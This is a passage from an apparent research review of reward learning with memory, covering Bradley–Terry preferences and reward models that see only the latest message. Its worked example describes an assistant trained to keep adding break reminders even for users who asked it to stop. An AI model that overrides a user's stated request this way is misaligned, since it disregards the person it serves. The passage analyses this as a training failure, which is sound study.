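A constant policy is therefore always among the best, as with a memoryless reward, so the pattern D, W, W is never the single best policy. Adding c to the state would solve this, because the person could then prefer delivering at c = 0 and waiting at the other values.

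A person who compares whole histories can express the rule without c by preferring D, W, W, D to D, D, W, W. But the agent must then learn which difference between the histories mattered. Colaço Carr and colleagues also note that earlier methods based on whole histories do not guarantee that memoryless policies perform as well as history-dependent ones.

### Earlier messages in a conversation

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose between two replies, and a reward model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The reward model computes its score from the text it receives, so an earlier message can affect the score only if that text contains it.

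Suppose an assistant can end a reply with a reminder to take a break. In 20% of conversations, the user has asked at the start for no more reminders, and the judges, who read the whole conversation, prefer the reply without one. In the other 80%, they prefer the reply with one. The reward model receives only the latest message and the two replies, and these inputs look the same in both kinds of conversation.

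Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model for such choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers the first reply at

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. To match the judges' choices, the reward model should score the reply with a reminder higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. A language model trained on these scores will learn to remind everyone, including the people who asked it to stop. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 80% more precise. If the reward model received the earlier request, it could learn to give the reminder a low score in those conversations.

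Giving the assistant a longer context would not help if the reward model still received only the latest message. The assistant would then be like the door robot with a perfect memory but a memoryless reward. If the reward model received the request but the assistant did not, the assistant would be like the robot that could not see its counter.

A model may also fail to use information that is in its text. In preliminary tests, Allchin adapted Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to his automaton tasks and did not let them write out their reasoning. On the counting tasks, the probe achieved 48% to 62% of the possible improvement over guessing with sequences of 8 symbols, but only 13% to 25% with 24 symbols. The tests used strings of symbols and no reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about how a reward model would handle a request made 24 messages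 ago.

What the judge sees also matters when policies are compared directly. Colaço Carr and colleagues say that methods based on pairwise preferences consistently outperform numerical rewards when a system interacts with a user over a few steps. Their own long experiments use simulated robots, so they do not test long conversations. They also describe a 2024 multi-turn method by Shani and others whose objective is based on preferences between final states. Such a comparison can take an early request into account if the final state contains the whole conversation, but not if it contains only the last exchange.
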